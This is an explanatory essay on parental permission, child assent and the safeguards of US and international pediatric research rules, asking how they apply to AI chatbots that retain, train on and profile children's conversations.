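# Parental Consent and Child Assent for AI Systems That Interact with Minors

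## What do consent, permission and assent mean when the person is a child?

Before researchers enrol a child in a study, they ordinarily seek permission from a parent or guardian and assent from the child, if the child is old enough to follow an explanation. The child may refuse. An independent review board must approve the study and its risks before the researchers approach either the parent or the child. This arrangement developed in American medicine and psychology in the second half of the twentieth century, and it exists because children cannot legally give the informed consent that research with adults depends on. AI chatbots raise a similar problem outside research. The companies that run them hold long records of what children have typed, and can store, reuse and analyze those records for years.

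For *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2025) obtained parental consent and youth assent to study real exchanges between young people and chatbots. Eleven users aged 13 to 21 donated 253 conversation logs from Character.AI, a service where users chat with AI-generated characters. The researchers removed identifying details by hand and chose eight excerpts for parents and experts in developmental psychology to judge in interviews. Their university's review board approved the study. Two related papers, which draw on a different set of 344 conversations, describe the order in which researchers sought consent and assent. For *Understanding Generative AI Risks for Youth* (2025), they enrolled parents first, invited each child only with the parent's agreement, and then interviewed the young people alone, partly to limit the parents' influence. For *YouthSafe* (2025),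 they explained the study to the teenagers in age-appropriate language and helped them export their chats only after they had assented.

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), so it did not need users to donate their chats. Its August 2025 privacy policy allows it to collect chat messages and train AI models on them, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. The terms of service, excerpted by ConductAtlas, also give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence over the characters that users create and the content those characters generate. Users accept all this by signing up. No rule required the company to submit its plans to a review board or to find out whether a 14-year-old had understood them. Giella (2026) reported in *List of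 States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that the company ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in 2025. It kept the old conversations, however, and they were nearly included in its bankruptcy sale in late 2026. The company then said that the deal would leave out under-18 accounts, as Bradbury (2026) described in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale*.

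The comparison is a little unfair to the company. A chatbot has to process a message to answer it, and users wouldn't want a consent form before each reply. The researchers also showed the excerpts to paid strangers and gave them links to the full logs, which is a considerable exposure even with names removed. But the donors had given their logs for that research and could have refused and kept using Character.AI, while someone who refuses the company's terms loses the service.

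### The terms

Consent, in the strict sense, is a competent person's free and informed agreement to something that will happen to them. It justifies what follows because the person affected chose it. An adult who volunteers for a painful experiment that will help only strangers, for example, has chosen to accept the pain. Proxy consent is agreement that one person gives on behalf of another who cannot legally consent, as when a daughter decides for a father with advanced dementia. The main case here is parental permission, which is a parent's or guardian's agreement to a child's participation.

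A parent's signature cannot do everything that consent does, because the parent is judging what is acceptable for someone else. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *Research Involving Children* (1977) therefore kept "consent" for "what a person may do autonomously" and used "permission" for what someone grants on another's behalf, which settled the American vocabulary. The distinction matters in practice because permission is open to checks that would insult an adult deciding for herself. A board can bar researchers from asking any parent, and a child can object after the parent has agreed. The theologians Paul Ramsey and Richard McCormick argued through the 1970s over the harder question of how far permission extends when a study offers the child no benefit.

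In everyday usage, "consent" often includes what the Commission calls permission. Yu and colleagues write of parental consent, and the US children's privacy law requires "verifiable parental consent", which means a service must take reasonable steps to confirm that the person agreeing is the child's parent. Yu and colleagues also apply one formula to all eleven donors, although anyone aged 18 or over is an adult in nearly every US state and would give consent without a parent's involvement.

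Assent is the child's own agreement. The current federal definition, in the eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions*, requires it to be affirmative: "Mere failure to object should not, absent affirmative agreement, be construed as assent." A nine-year-old who shrugs while the nurse prepares the needle has not assented. Tapping "I agree" under a page of terms is an affirmative act, but it is hard to know what the child has agreed to. The National Commission would not have accepted the tap alone, because it wanted children to receive the disclosures that informed consent requires, in appropriate language and free from duress.

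Dissent is a child's refusal or objection, in words or behavior. It is more than the absence of assent, and a child can dissent long before being able to assent, as a baby does by screaming and pulling away. The Commission held that a child's objection should be binding at any age, with one exception. Parents may override it when the study offers a direct benefit (a gain to that child rather than knowledge that helps others) that is important to the child's health or welfare and available only through the research. The standard example is an experimental drug for a grave illness. Even then, the Commission thought, the decision to override becomes more serious as the child matures.

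### From Nuremberg to the rules of 1983

Modern research ethics began with the Nuremberg Code, ten conditions for permissible research that American judges set down in 1947 when they tried German doctors for experiments on concentration camp prisoners. The first condition makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires that the subject have the legal capacity to give it. Children lack that capacity, and the Code has no provision for anyone to consent in their place. Read literally, it forbids all research on children, even weighing them for a growth chart.

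Hardly anyone read the requirement for the subject's own consent literally. The 1954 field trial of the Salk polio vaccine involved more than a million American schoolchildren, whose parents signed forms asking for them to take part. Medical researchers accepted a parent's signature in place of the subject's consent, without much argument about why it should be enough.

The hepatitis studies at Willowbrook showed that a parent's signature may not be enough to justify research on a child. Willowbrook State School, on Staten Island in New York, was an overcrowded institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where hepatitis was widespread. From 1956, the pediatrician Saul Krugman and his colleagues deliberately infected newly admitted children with the virus to study the disease and ways of preventing it. They had the parents' written agreement. Krugman argued that most of the children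 would have caught hepatitis anyway, and that those in his special unit were safer from the other infections in the wards. The work did help to distinguish two forms of the disease. Critics, including the physician Henry Beecher in a famous 1966 article on unethical research, answered that nobody may give a child a disease for the sake of other people. They also objected to the pressure on parents. When Willowbrook closed to new admissions for lack of room, the hepatitis unit still had places, so for some desperate families agreeing to the study was the quickest way in. Those parents signed, and may even have understood the form, but they had very little freedom to refuse.

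Congress set up the National Commission in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Children were among the groups the Commission had to consider. It chose not to exclude them from research, as a literal reading of the Nuremberg Code would have required, because exclusion could also harm children. Some diseases occur only in childhood, results from adults do not transfer reliably to infants, and some accepted treatments had turned out to be harmful when studied. The Commission's 1977 report therefore set conditions on the research. A review board must first find the study sound and its risks acceptable. Parents must then give permission, and children must assent from about the age of seven, when the Commission believed they can generally understand a study's purpose and say what they want. Where parental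 permission would not protect the child, as in research on abused or neglected children, the board may substitute another safeguard. The members were unanimous except on studies that carry more than minimal risk and offer the child no direct benefit, where two of them dissented.

The National Commission defined minimal risk as the level of harm that healthy children normally meet in daily life or in routine examinations. Most questionnaires qualify, but a chat log may not, because the Commission counted disclosure as a harm. A study that gathers information that could hurt a child if it came out qualifies only if the researchers can keep it confidential, and a study that shares information with people or institutions who may use it against the child does not qualify. By that standard, collecting a teenager's messages about self-harm is risky even though it involves no physical contact.

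The federal government turned most of this into regulation on March 8, 1983, according to the source note in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 46.402 Definitions* (2020). The regulations kept the words "permission" and "assent" but dropped the fixed age of seven. They also allowed fewer kinds of adults to give permission. The Commission would have accepted a step-parent, aunt or grandparent with a close and continuing relationship to the child, but the regulations define a parent as biological or adoptive and require anyone else to have the legal standing of a guardian.

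The pediatric model, including later practice, has six safeguards: prior independent review, parental permission, assent, respect for dissent, the right to withdraw, and re-consent, which means asking for the person's own consent once they reach adulthood. Its scope is limited because the Commission defined research as a formal investigation that aims at "generalizable knowledge", and the federal rules mainly apply to studies that the government conducts or funds. A company that trains an AI system on its customers' chats to improve a product ordinarily falls outside both the definition and the rules, even if the activity closely resembles an experiment.

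### Where a chat goes

A child's message to a chatbot goes from the phone to the company's computers, where a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes a reply based on the conversation so far. Answering does not change the model, and it retains nothing after the conversation ends. However, the company usually has a transcript, and what happens to the child's words after that depends on how the company handles it.

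AI memory is the use of information from past conversations in later ones with the same user. A service can do this by writing short notes ("has a little brother", "hates fractions", "parents are separating") and adding them to the model's input whenever the user returns. It can also search old transcripts for passages relevant to the new question. To the child, the chatbot then seems to know him. This can be useful, since a tutor that recalls last week's mistakes is better than one that starts over. But something a child typed at eleven in a bad week can also shape the replies he gets at thirteen, and a note can remain after he has deleted the conversation it came from.

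Training reuse means that a company trains or improves a model with conversations it first collected in order to answer users. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that its output comes closer to what the company wants. One child's chats contribute a tiny part of that adjustment, mixed in with everybody else's, and deleting the transcript afterwards does not remove it. OpenAI tells users in a March 2026 help page, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, that ChatGPT improves by training on their conversations unless they opt out. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of six leading US developers and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default, and that some keep the chats indefinitely. An opt-out treats silence as agreement, which the federal definition of assent rules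 out. Silence is also weak evidence that a user agrees, because privacy policies, as Stanford University (2025) noted in its account of the study, are often written in "convoluted legal language".

Conversational profiling means inferring a user's age, traits, moods, interests or risks from what they say to an AI. Spelling, a mention of homework and a burst of messages at three in the afternoon may suggest that the user is a schoolchild, and a change of tone over several weeks may suggest that the child is depressed. Character.AI gave risk scores to users it had flagged, and according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), those scores were stored with chats linked to each user's profile and IP address. A profile contains information that the child never supplied and the parent may not know, so neither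 could have had it in mind when they agreed.

Profiles can also protect children. The experts whom Yu and colleagues interviewed looked at how often a young person returned to self-harm, and for how long, whereas the parents tended to judge a conversation by a single alarming sentence. Software that followed the experts' advice would have to keep a child's conversations and compare them over months, so a family that refused all memory and profiling would also be refusing this help.

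A parent who gives permission for a study can read what the researchers intend to do, to whom, and roughly for how long, but approving a chatbot account means agreeing to the storage and use of conversations the child has not yet had, on subjects nobody can predict, for models the company may not yet have designed. Can permission and assent, together with the other safeguards of pediatric research, govern what AI services retain, train on and infer from children's conversations? Where they cannot, what should take their place?

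## How does pediatric research divide the decision?

The American rules for research on children are in Subpart D of 45 CFR 46, the federal regulation on human research subjects. They cover every study with children that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) conducts or funds. A review board decides first, then the parents, then the child. Each can ordinarily stop a study that the others would allow, and neither a parent nor a child can overrule the board's rejection.

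The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own set of rules for trials of drugs and medical devices. NIH's *IRB Member Update* (2026), a newsletter for members of the review board at the National Institutes of Health, describes the two sets as nearly identical. The FDA's rules also apply when a drug company funds a trial entirely with its own money. American law therefore already requires some private businesses to go to a review board before they test a product on children.

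### What the board decides before anyone asks a parent

The board classifies a study by its level of risk and whether it could benefit the child. Subpart D has four categories, which people in the field call by their section numbers.

| Section | What the board must find | Whose permission |
|---|---|---|
| 404 | The risk is no more than minimal. | One parent can be enough. |
| 405 | The risk is more than minimal, but a prospect of direct benefit to the child justifies it, and the balance is at least as good as the alternatives offer. | One parent can be enough. |
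| 406 | The child gains nothing directly. The risk is only a minor increase over minimal, the experience resembles what the child's situation already involves, and the study should yield vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. | Both parents, with exceptions. |
| 407 | The study fits none of the other sections but could help with a serious problem affecting children's health or welfare. HHS makes the final decision. | Both parents, with exceptions. |

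The federal definition of minimal risk drops the National Commission's reference to healthy children, which leaves open whose daily life the board should use as the standard. A girl in a violent neighborhood faces more harm in a normal week than most children, and a board that used her daily life as the standard could justify exposing her to riskier research. FDA's *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022), a nonbinding draft guidance, avoids this by using healthy children of the same age in safe surroundings as the standard. A single blood draw, a chest X-ray or a survey may qualify as minimal risk.

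In research that poses a minor increase over minimal risk, any harm should be temporary and reversible, and the chance of severe pain should be extremely small. The FDA's examples include collecting urine through a catheter and drawing bone marrow with topical pain relief, procedures that a parent might not expect the word "minor" to cover.

Boards disagree about where these lines fall. For a 2004 article in the medical journal *JAMA*, Shah, Whittle and colleagues asked 188 board chairs to classify the risk of common procedures. For allergy skin testing, 23 percent of the chairs chose minimal risk, 43 percent chose a minor increase over minimal risk, and 27 percent chose something higher. A study that used the test purely for research could go ahead with one parent's signature at one hospital but be ineligible for approval through the ordinary process at another.

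The FDA counts as direct benefit only what the child may gain from the drug or device under study, not extras such as the physical exams that come with a trial. Researchers don't need to have proved that the drug works. Results in adults, or sometimes only in animals, can support a prospect of direct benefit if the children will take a large enough dose for long enough to benefit. The board must also ask whether the study needs children, since researchers should not enroll them to answer a question that a study of adults could answer.

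Most studies combine several procedures, and the board has to judge each research procedure separately. The FDA calls this component analysis. Without it, researchers could add a risky biopsy to a trial of a promising drug and use the drug's benefits to justify both.

Under these conditions, a board would have had little basis for approving the hepatitis experiments at Willowbrook. Krugman's argument that the children in his special unit were safer from other infections would not have counted, because that protection came from the unit, not the virus. If he had argued that a controlled infection gave a child immunity, the board would have had to compare deliberate infection with the alternatives, including a place in the clean unit without the virus. This reasoning does not depend on parental consent, so a board applying it would have refused the study before any parent saw a form.

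A board that cannot approve a study under sections 404 to 406 may refer it to HHS under section 407. The Secretary must consult a panel of experts and invite public comment, and may then allow the research if it could help with a serious problem and follows sound ethical principles. Section 407 sets no limit on risk, but parents must still give permission and researchers must seek the children's assent. Sponsors, researchers and boards often hesitate to use this route, according to PRIM&R, a professional association for research ethics, so a board's refusal will often be final.

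### What is left to parents and children

Once the board has found the risk acceptable, it decides how many parents must agree. It may accept one parent's permission for research under sections 404 and 405. Research under sections 406 and 407 requires both parents' permission, unless one parent is dead, unknown, incompetent or not reasonably available, or only one has legal responsibility for the child. Either parent can therefore veto a study that exposes a child to more than minimal risk for other people's benefit. The board can also waive parental permission, for example for children whose parents have abused or neglected them and for some studies of adolescents.

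The board also decides whether the researchers need the children's assent. It considers the children's age, maturity and psychological state, either for the whole group or for each child. The FDA notes that boards often consider children capable of assenting from the age of seven. If the board finds the children capable, each child ordinarily has to say yes, and a child who says no does not take part.

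Researchers do not need assent from children whose capacity is so limited that they cannot reasonably be consulted. The board may also waive assent in a minimal-risk study that researchers could not practicably carry out otherwise, if the waiver does not harm the children's rights or welfare. A third exception, which comes from the National Commission and remains in Subpart D, is more troubling. It allows a study to proceed without the child's assent if the study offers an important direct benefit that is available only in the research. Researchers can therefore enroll a ten-year-old with a failing liver in a trial he has refused to join.

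Parents cannot invoke that exception themselves. Unless the board finds that the treatment meets both conditions, a mother cannot enroll her son against his will, even if she is certain that the trial is good for him.

Subpart D differs from the National Commission on dissent by children too young to assent. The regulation protects a child's refusal only by requiring assent, and it requires assent only from children the board considers capable of giving it. A two-year-old who resists a needle in a study that cannot help her therefore has no right under Subpart D to stop the procedure, though her parents could withdraw her and many researchers would stop anyway.

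Wards of the state, who include many children in foster care, have extra protection because the guardian who gives permission may be an agency. They can join research under section 406 or 407 only if it concerns their status as wards or takes place in a setting, such as a school or hospital, where most of the participating children are not wards. The board must also require an advocate for each ward, in addition to the guardian. The advocate acts in the child's best interests for as long as the study lasts and may have no other tie to the research, the investigators or the guardian organization. One advocate may serve several children. These extra conditions don't apply to minimal-risk studies or to riskier studies that offer a direct benefit.

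### Three studies under the rules

Suppose a researcher with an HHS grant wants to ask 12-year-olds at a school how they sleep and how late they use their phones. Most surveys of adults are exempt from the federal regulation, but Subpart D does not extend that exemption to surveys and interviews with children, so a review board must consider the study. If the researcher can keep the answers confidential, the board will probably approve it under section 404. One parent must then give permission, and the child must agree. Because the questionnaire offers the child no direct benefit, the parent cannot override the child's refusal.

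A parent's silence is not permission, although schools often find it easier to send a notice home and count every family that does not reply as willing. Before a study could rely on silence, the board would have to waive permission on much the same terms as it can waive assent in a minimal-risk study. If the researcher added questions about drugs or self-harm, the board might not find the risk minimal, since a leaked answer could hurt the child.

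A more complicated case is a company's trial of a new inhaled drug in children aged six to eleven with poorly controlled asthma. Half will receive the drug and half an inactive inhaler, and all will keep taking their usual medicines. An experimental drug is unlikely to count as minimal risk. But good results in adults could support the claim that it offers children a prospect of direct benefit, so the board can consider the drug under the FDA's equivalent of section 405.

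The inactive inhaler cannot help anyone, so the board must hold it to the stricter limits for procedures without benefit. Given for a few weeks on top of normal treatment, it would probably pass as minimal risk. If the company wanted to take away a medicine that works, the risk of doing so could not exceed a minor increase over minimal risk, and the board would look at whether the children had a rescue treatment for an attack. At that level of risk, both parents of every child would have to agree, because nobody knows at enrollment who will get the inactive inhaler.

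NIH describes a trial in which sick children received infusions of either an experimental product or a placebo. Some hospitals gave the infusions through PICC lines, which are catheters that run into a large vein leading to the heart. The FDA accepted the lines for children who received the product, because the product might help them. It found that using the lines for children on placebo broke its rules, because the lines carried more than minimal risk and offered those children no benefit.

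Whether a child can refuse the asthma trial depends on what other treatments remain. If other effective drugs are on the market, a board would struggle to find that the benefit is available only in the trial, so a nine-year-old's refusal should be final. If his asthma is severe and every approved drug has failed, the board may decide that his assent is unnecessary, which leaves the decision to his parents. Even then, the exception fits a placebo trial badly, because a boy enrolled over his objection has an even chance of getting an inhaler that cannot help him. The parents' refusal is final in either case.

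A lumbar puncture, in which a doctor takes fluid from around the spinal cord through a needle in the lower back, can leave a child with a headache for days and in rare cases causes infection or bleeding. Suppose researchers want spinal fluid from children with leukemia to learn how the disease reaches the brain. The procedure carries more than minimal risk and offers these children no direct benefit, so the study has to meet section 406.

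A board could reasonably treat the lumbar puncture as a minor increase over minimal risk, since the FDA says that taking a bone marrow sample may be one. It would want an experienced doctor and good pain relief, though sedation would add risks. Children with leukemia often have lumbar punctures during treatment, so the procedure would be familiar to them, and the board might accept that the knowledge gained is vital to understanding their disease. Both parents must then agree, as must any child capable of assent. Neither the exception for direct benefit nor the waiver for minimal-risk research applies, so a refusal by either parent or the child is final.

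The researchers might also want fluid from healthy children for comparison. Even if a patient's 14-year-old brother volunteers and both parents support him, the board cannot approve the procedure. Section 406 covers only research into a disorder or condition of the children who take part, and NIH tells its board members that healthy children may undergo only minimal-risk procedures. Unless HHS approves the study under section 407, researchers may not ask the boy or his parents to agree, no matter how good his reasons are or how well his parents understand the risks.

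With the patients, the doctor could reduce the risk by drawing a little extra fluid during a puncture the child already needs for treatment. The research would then add only the risk of taking the extra fluid. The FDA encourages researchers to use procedures that are already part of a child's care. A board can ask for this kind of change, but a parent given a consent form usually can't.

### A child's refusal outside the United States

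The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the best-known statement of ethics for medical research, gives a child's refusal more weight than Subpart D does. Under the 2024 version, researchers must seek assent from anyone who can give it but cannot consent, and should respect that person's dissent, with no exception for research that may benefit the person. The declaration also limits research that offers the person no benefit to minimal risk and minimal burden, so it would not allow the leukemia study if the puncture counted as a minor increase over minimal risk.

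Guideline 17 of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), which writes ethical guidance with the World Health Organization, is closer to the American position. Researchers must generally respect a child's refusal, except in unusual cases where taking part is the child's best medical option. The guideline also lets a committee approve a minor increase over minimal risk when the study has compelling social value and researchers cannot do it in adults.

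The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, unlike either document, is itself law. It covers trials of medicines and requires the investigator to respect a minor's explicit wish to refuse or withdraw at any time, if the minor can form an opinion and assess the information. It makes no exception for trials that might directly benefit the minor, and member states may also require assent. The directive it replaced required the investigator only to consider the minor's wish.

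In the United States, the parents of the nine-year-old with severe asthma might therefore be able to enroll him in the trial over his objection. In the EU, they could not do so if he understood enough about the trial to assess it. That condition leaves adults some room to decide that a child who says no has not understood.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

HHS (2024) last amended Subpart D in October 2024, when it updated the references to the Common Rule, the general regulation on human subjects in Subpart A. The amendment did not change the risk categories or the requirements for permission and assent.

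HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would exempt more low-risk research and simplify the review of small changes to a study. The statement does not mention Subpart D. In July 2026, the *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda Summary* (2026) from APLU, an association of public universities, listed the revision at the proposed-rule stage. HHS had still not published the text as of September 20, according to *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a critical newsletter article.

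New exemptions would not automatically apply to research on children. Subpart D lists the applicable exemptions by number, and it refers to the Common Rule as it stood on October 1, 2018. On a plain reading, HHS would also have to amend Subpart D.

The FDA also plans to require a single review board for trials at several sites, as part of a package HHS announced in June 2026. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that most of the package consists of proposals, draft guidance and voluntary pilots. If the requirement takes effect, all the hospitals in a trial would use one board's interpretation of "minor increase". That would remove the inconsistency between sites, but there would be no second board that could catch a mistake.

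### The six safeguards

Subpart D does not contain the whole pediatric model. Withdrawal comes from the Common Rule, and the clearest statements on dissent and re-consent are in the international documents. Together they supply the six safeguards:

1. Prior independent review. People independent of the study judge its risks, its benefits and its need for children before anyone approaches a family. They can demand changes or refuse the study outright.

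2. Parental permission. A parent agrees to a particular study after receiving the information that an adult volunteer would need. Where the child bears more than minimal risk and gains nothing, both parents ordinarily have to agree.

3. Assent. A child who is capable of agreeing hears an explanation that he or she can follow, and then says yes. The board, not the researcher or the parent, decides which children are capable and whether the study may do without their assent.

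4. Respect for dissent. A child's objection stops the research as far as that child is concerned. American boards may make an exception for an important benefit that the child cannot get elsewhere, and the protection is weakest for children too young to assent.

5. Withdrawal. Under the Common Rule, researchers must tell participants that they can leave at any time without penalty or loss of benefits to which they are otherwise entitled. Leaving stops the collection of new information, but American researchers may generally keep and analyze what they already have.

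6. Re-consent at adulthood. Subpart D defines children as people below the legal age of consent for the procedures in the study. Someone who passes that age is no longer a child under the regulation, and a parent's permission cannot authorize any further procedures. CIOMS and the EU regulation both require researchers to obtain the new adult's own consent before he or she continues in the study, though it is less clear what they owe a person whose data they hold but whom they no longer see.

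## What gives a parent the authority to consent, and what does a child's assent add?

Under Subpart D, a mother can permit a researcher to draw blood from her healthy six-year-old son for a study that will not benefit him. If the researcher drew the blood from her, her own consent would justify it. The regulation does not explain why her agreement should also justify drawing it from her son.

Some philosophers treat the authority as the parents' own. *The ethical issues regarding consent to clinical trials*, a literature review on trials with newborns, reports arguments that deciding for a child is part of being a parent, that families have a right to privacy, and that raising children is part of deciding how to live one's own life. *Children and bioethics* takes the view that parents decide because they usually know the child best and care most, and that their permission exists to serve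 the child's welfare. Requiring their permission also limits the power of whoever is asking. Both views can justify a parent's consent to treatment for an ear infection. The second has trouble with research that doesn't directly benefit the child, because a parent who may act only for the child's welfare seems to have no reason to say yes.

### Ramsey against McCormick

Paul Ramsey, a Methodist theologian, accepted that conclusion in *The Patient as Person* (1970). He argued that consent makes the subject a partner in the research. An adult who takes a risk for strangers adopts the researcher's purpose as her own, but a young child cannot do this, and nobody can do it for him. Ramsey wrote that "no parent is morally competent" to submit a child to experiments that have no diagnostic or therapeutic significance for that child. In his view, parents may agree to an experimental treatment for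 a sick child because caring for the child is their job.

Ramsey argued that even a perfectly safe study could wrong the child. He compared such research to offensive touching, which the law treats as a wrong even when it causes no injury.

Ramsey's rule is hard to accept in practice. Like a literal reading of the Nuremberg Code, it would rule out even weighing healthy babies for a growth chart. Ramsey conceded in 1976 that his rule could hold back children's medicine, and concluded that researchers must "sin bravely". That may be honest, but a review board can hardly approve research it considers wrong. His premise also seems to condemn much of ordinary family life. Parents take a bored toddler to visit a sick great-aunt for her sake, without his consent, and few people think this wrongs him.

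Richard McCormick, a Jesuit theologian, answered Ramsey in a 1974 article, "Proxy Consent in the Experimentation Situation". He argued that a parent's consent to medical treatment, which everyone accepts, is valid because the child would agree if he could. The child would agree because he ought to, since life and health are goods that any human being should want. McCormick then applied the same reasoning to other people's health. *Proxy consent to clinical research participation* calls this an "argument from ought", and quotes his claim that people flourish partly by sharing in the work of keeping everyone healthy. He concluded that a parent may presume a child's agreement to research that helps others only if it demands very little of the child, because anything more would be generosity, which only the person himself can offer.

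McCormick's conclusion is easier to live with than Ramsey's, but his argument is weaker. A baby has no duties, so it is odd to say what he ought to do for medical science. The presumed agreement also adds nothing to the argument, because McCormick doesn't know what the child would choose and substitutes what the child should choose. If that is enough, it is hard to see why researchers could not take blood from an unwilling adult, who has the same duty and can understand it. Ramsey made this objection in a reply titled "The Enforcement of Morals". McCormick could answer that an adult is able to refuse and a baby is not, but then the research is permissible because the child cannot object, which was Ramsey's original complaint.

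The philosopher Terrence Ackerman appealed to upbringing instead of the imaginary agreement. Parents may do things to a child to make him a decent person, and may sometimes impose on him for the sake of others, especially relatives. As *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life* explains, Ackerman would therefore limit the risks of research without direct benefit to those that parents may properly impose at home for a child's moral education. *Does benefit justify research with children?* connects this idea to a story from the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin. Researchers want a blood sample from a boy for a study of disease in the population. The boy refuses, but his father insists because he wants a son who helps other people. Many parents would sympathize with the father. But a blood draw can't teach a six-month-old to help others, so moral education cannot justify research on the children least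 able to speak for themselves. Under Subpart D, the boy's refusal would also override his father's permission if the review board had found him capable of assent.

### How much may a parent decide?

The usual standard for deciding on a child's behalf is the child's best interests. In its strict form, the person deciding must choose the option with the highest net benefit for the child. A healthy child rarely gains more from a lumbar puncture than from staying at home, so a parent following this standard would refuse nearly all research that doesn't directly benefit the child. Ramsey reached the same conclusion on theological grounds.

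In *Parental Refusals of Medical Treatment* (2004), the pediatrician Diekema argued that hardly anyone applies the best-interests standard strictly, and that nobody should. He found four faults with it. What is best for a child is often unclear, as with surgery for a cleft lip. It also depends on values, so a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion for her son may sincerely believe that she is saving him from something worse than death. Doctors tend to reduce a child's interests to medical ones, and more readily count the added chance of surviving leukemia than the misery of chemotherapy. Parents also have other people to think about. Diekema admits that taking his children in the car when he goes out for coffee and a video is not in their best interests, but he sees no duty to stay home.

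Diekema proposed a harm threshold, under which the state should override parents only when their decision puts the child at substantial risk of serious harm. He added further tests, listed in Physicians Insurance's *Ethical Conflict*, such as whether the harm is imminent and whether the refused treatment is necessary to prevent it. Saunders (2020) notes that some writers now speak of a "harm consensus", although it has critics. One difficulty is that Diekema took the principle from John Stuart Mill, who used it to protect adults' choices about their own lives, while a parent's choice is about the child's life.

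A more serious problem with applying the threshold to research is that it covers when the state may overrule a parent to help a child, such as when a mother refuses chemotherapy. It doesn't settle what researchers may ask of a family, because they want something from the child. Review boards hold researchers to a much stricter limit. A father may let his healthy 14-year-old play tackle football, but he may not volunteer him for the lumbar puncture in the leukemia study, even if football is more dangerous.

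Lainie Ross, a pediatrician and philosopher, comes closer to explaining what a parent may permit. Under her model of constrained parental autonomy, as Diekema summarizes it, parents may put the family's interests ahead of one child's best interests, so long as every child's basic needs are secure. They may not abuse, neglect or exploit a child, and they must provide the goods, skills, liberties and opportunities that a child needs to become an adult who can form and follow a plan of life. On this model, the mother of the six-year-old does not have to claim that he would have volunteered. She can permit the blood draw because her family helps with such things and the burden on him is very small. Hard cases will depend on what counts as exploitation.

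In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that children have some rights in trust, meaning rights that are kept for them until they are old enough to use them. A small girl cannot yet choose a religion, a career or whether to have children, but adults can violate her right to make these choices later by closing off the options now. Sterilizing her would do so, even though she might not notice the loss for twenty years.

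Every upbringing closes some options. A boy who spends his childhood at the piano, for example, will not become an Olympic gymnast. Parents also can't base their decisions on what the future adult would want. Sibley, Pollard and colleagues (2016) point out in *Developing a new justification for assent* that nobody can know this, and that the parents' decisions help to form the adult whose wishes they are trying to predict. Feinberg's right to an open future is therefore most useful for preventing serious, permanent losses when a parent could wait and let the child decide later.

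### A court rules on parental authority

American courts have seldom considered whether a parent may volunteer a child for research that does not benefit the child. The best-known ruling is the Maryland Court of Appeals' *Ericka Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc.* (2001). Researchers at the institute, a Baltimore children's hospital and research center affiliated with Johns Hopkins University, studied how cheaply landlords could make old houses safer from lead paint, which can damage a child's brain. They compared houses given three levels of partial repair with two control groups: houses supposedly cleared of lead and modern houses that had never had any. They encouraged landlords to rent to families with young children, and over two years they compared the lead in the children's blood with the lead in their household dust.

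Ericka Grimes was a baby in one of the supposedly cleared houses. The researchers found "hot spots" of lead dust there but did not tell her mother until more than nine months after they had collected the samples. By then, a blood test had shown that Ericka's lead level was high. The consent form had not clearly explained that the researchers expected some children to accumulate lead. Because federal rules restrict the use of healthy children as controls, the university's review board had suggested that the researchers describe the control children as gaining some benefit and change the consent forms to match.

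Ericka's mother and another mother sued. The trial courts dismissed both cases because, they ruled, the institute owed the children no legal duty. The Court of Appeals reversed those rulings and also held, though it did not need to, that a parent in Maryland cannot consent to a child's participation in nontherapeutic research with "any risk of injury or damage to the health of the subject". The majority reasoned that the child's best interests outweigh both the parent's wishes and the good of all other children, so no amount of information could have made the mothers' agreement sufficient.

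Judge Raker agreed that the cases should go back for trial but refused to join the rest of the opinion, which she thought went far beyond the question on appeal. Schwartz (2002), a Maryland assistant attorney general writing in a personal capacity, made the same point in *The Kennedy Krieger Case*, classing the passage on parents as dictum, a remark that was unnecessary to the decision and does not bind later courts. The passage also alarmed researchers. One university noted that even a questionnaire might briefly upset a child. Two months later the court explained that "any risk" meant any articulable risk beyond the minimal kind found in every activity, and that it had in mind only studies with no medical benefit to the child.

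With that explanation, the court moved from a position near Ramsey's to one near McCormick's, but its standard was still stricter than Subpart D. Read literally, that standard would stop a Maryland parent from permitting the lumbar punctures that a board could approve under section 406 for children with leukemia.

Ross and others defended the study itself. About 95 percent of the housing in the poor neighborhoods where many of the institute's patients lived had lead paint, so these children might well have lived with lead anyway, in houses that nobody had repaired or tested. Krugman had made a similar argument about hepatitis at Willowbrook, but he gave children a virus, while the Baltimore researchers helped landlords get public loans and grants for repairs. The institute reported that blood lead stayed level or fell in most of the children, though it rose in a few. The court had a stronger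 argument about the duty to warn, because Ericka's mother could not use whatever authority she had to protect her daughter while the researchers withheld the dust results.

### Why ask the child?

William Bartholome, a pediatrician, spent a decade persuading his colleagues that a child's agreement is more than a courtesy, even when a parent has the authority to decide. He wrote the first draft of the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Informed Consent, Parental Permission, and Assent in Pediatric Practice* (1995), which deals mainly with medical care and gives assent four elements. The doctor helps the child understand his condition in a way that suits his age, and tells him what to expect from the tests and treatment. The doctor then assesses how much the child has understood and what is influencing him, including pressure from adults. The doctor asks whether the child is willing only after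 these steps.

The Academy added that nobody should ask for a child's view without intending to weigh it seriously. If the treatment will go ahead whatever the child says, the doctor should tell the child that. It also advised against "assent forms", which it thought could never replace a conversation with the child. Researchers adopted the forms anyway, and did not always have that conversation. *Why children's research assent matters* (2026) cites findings that up to a third of school-aged children in a randomized trial had no part in the decision to join, according to their parents.

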